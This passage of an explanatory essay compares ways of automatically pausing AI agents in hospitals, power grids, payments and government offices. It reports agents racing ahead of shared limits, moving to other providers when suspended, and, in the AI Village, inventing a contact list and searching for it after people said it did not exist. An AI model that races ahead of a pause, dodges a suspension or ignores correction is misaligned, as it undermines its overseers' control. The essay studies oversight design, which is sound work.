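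The table applies these conditions to AI agents in four other settings. The entries are general judgments, and individual hospitals or agencies will differ.

| Condition | Hospital | Power grid | Payments | Government office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal readable in seconds | For an extreme dose, but not a wrong diagnosis | Yes | For unusual amounts or speed | Rarely |
| One gate for all actions | For some drug orders | No, controls are spread across the grid | For one card, but not for all payments | Often, within one agency |
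| Authority everyone obeys | Within the hospital | Within one operator's area | Only within each bank or network | Within the agency |
| Safe stopped state | For bookings, but not for life support | Only with a fallback | Usually, for a short time | For days, but not months |
| Actions people can undo | An order, but not a dose already given | Switching, but not damaged equipment | Many card payments, but fewer instant transfers | Most decisions, often late |
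| People able to use the pause | If staff are free to take over | Yes, in staffed control rooms | For large or unusual payments | If enough trained staff remain |

Payments are the closest match to markets. A bank checks a card payment before approving it and can decline it almost at once. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia. The service lets some customers of two banks authorize an AI agent to make purchases. According to Reid and colleagues, the shop and the banks can each tell that an agent made the purchase. A bank could therefore suspend the agent while its owner kept using the card. But the agent might also have access to bank transfers or a digital wallet, and no single institution can block all of these.

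Power grids have the clearest signals and long experience with automatic stops. Relays can disconnect an overloaded line in a fraction of a second. But power plants have to produce electricity as people use it, and disconnecting one line shifts its load to others. On 14 August 2003, lines and power plants in the United States and Canada disconnected one after another, and about 50 million people lost power. An AI agent that controls part of a grid therefore needs something to take over when it stops, such as a simpler program with fixed settings.

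In a hospital, the right way to stop an agent depends on its task. Pausing an agent that books appointments for an hour does little harm, but stopping one that adjusts a drug drip could be fatal unless the pump keeps a safe setting and a nurse can take over. Many pumps already have hard limits that a nurse cannot exceed and soft limits that a nurse can dismiss, like the two kinds of block at Citigroup. These limits can catch a dose ten times too large, but they may miss a normal dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

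Government offices seem well suited to automatic stops, because an agency usually has a clear chain of command and can correct its decisions. But they usually lack a fast signal that something has gone wrong. A wrongly refused benefit looks like a correctly refused one until somebody reviews the case, which may take months. Pausing the agent also hurts applicants who need the money for rent, unless staff can process their claims by hand.

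Keeping such staff takes deliberate effort. Reid and colleagues warn that people who merely oversee automated work can lose the skills they need to judge it. They suggest keeping some decisions for people and planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. They also propose a maximum workload for reviewers, so that if the queue grows too long, the system would slow down or pause its less important agents. This limits the agents' speed to what the people responsible for them can review, which a limit on the agents alone does not do.

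### Agents that expect the limit

Agents that share a limit can also produce a magnet effect. Suppose ten agents share a system that pauses all of them after 900 searches a day. Each needs 80 searches, so together they would use 800 and avoid the pause. If each agent runs 20 extra searches early in case the pause comes, they reach 900 and trigger the pause themselves.

Some evidence suggests that agents overuse shared resources. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture. In most rounds the models used it up quickly, although they could have sustained it. The simulation had no halt for the models to anticipate, so it supports only part of the argument.

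Reid and colleagues propose hiding the thresholds on shared resources from the agents. This would make it harder for agents to rush ahead of a pause, but their owners could no longer plan around a known rule, which the Brady report wanted investors to be able to do. An agent that reaches a hidden limit often enough could also work out roughly where it is. Giving each agent its own allowance of 90 searches is simpler, because one agent's searches then don't bring any other agent closer to a pause.

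Evidence from China's market closures in 2016 and Ackert's laboratory markets also favors short pauses. An agent that will lose access for a minute has less reason to hurry than one that will lose it until the next day.

Agents may also go to another provider when one suspends them, as some sellers went to other exchanges when New York slowed trading in 2010. Suppose three clinics each receive 10,000 booking requests an hour from patients' agents, and each suspends agents when requests exceed 14,000. If one clinic suspends agents by mistake, its requests go to the other two, which then receive 15,000 each and suspend agents as well. Each clinic's limit is safe on its own, but together the stops push the load from one clinic to the next, as happened on the power grid in 2003.

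London traders mostly waited out short halts because an auction would soon follow. A clinic could give agents a similar reason to wait by keeping their places in a queue and telling them when to return. That would not help a patient who needed an appointment right away.

### Harm too slow to trigger a stop

A threshold set for sudden changes will miss gradual ones, as price bands miss a steady decline. Suppose a benefits agent wrongly cuts 2,000 people's payments by $10 a week, and an automatic limit blocks any cut above $100. None of these cuts would trigger the limit, but together those people would lose more than $1 million in a year.

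The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days looking for it.

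People noticed the mistake and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the agents kept searching until a person stopped them. Nothing in the account suggests unusual speed, spending or access, so limits on those would probably not have stopped the search. Either an end date for the task or a requirement for evidence of where the file had come from would have limited the waste.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more harm, but more slowly. It used a fixed program, not an AI agent, to calculate welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. The national ombudsman had reported on complaints about the scheme in April 2017, more than two years before it ended, so people had a warning and plenty of time to stop it without an automatic mechanism.

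Catching slow harm requires a comparison with a fixed starting point, like the one the market-wide halt uses. In the benefits example, comparing the group's monthly payments with those from before the agent started would reveal a shortfall of more than $80,000. Somebody able and willing to suspend the agent would have to see that figure. With an expiry date, stopping the agent would depend less on that person's willingness, because the agent would stop unless somebody reviewed its work and renewed its authority.
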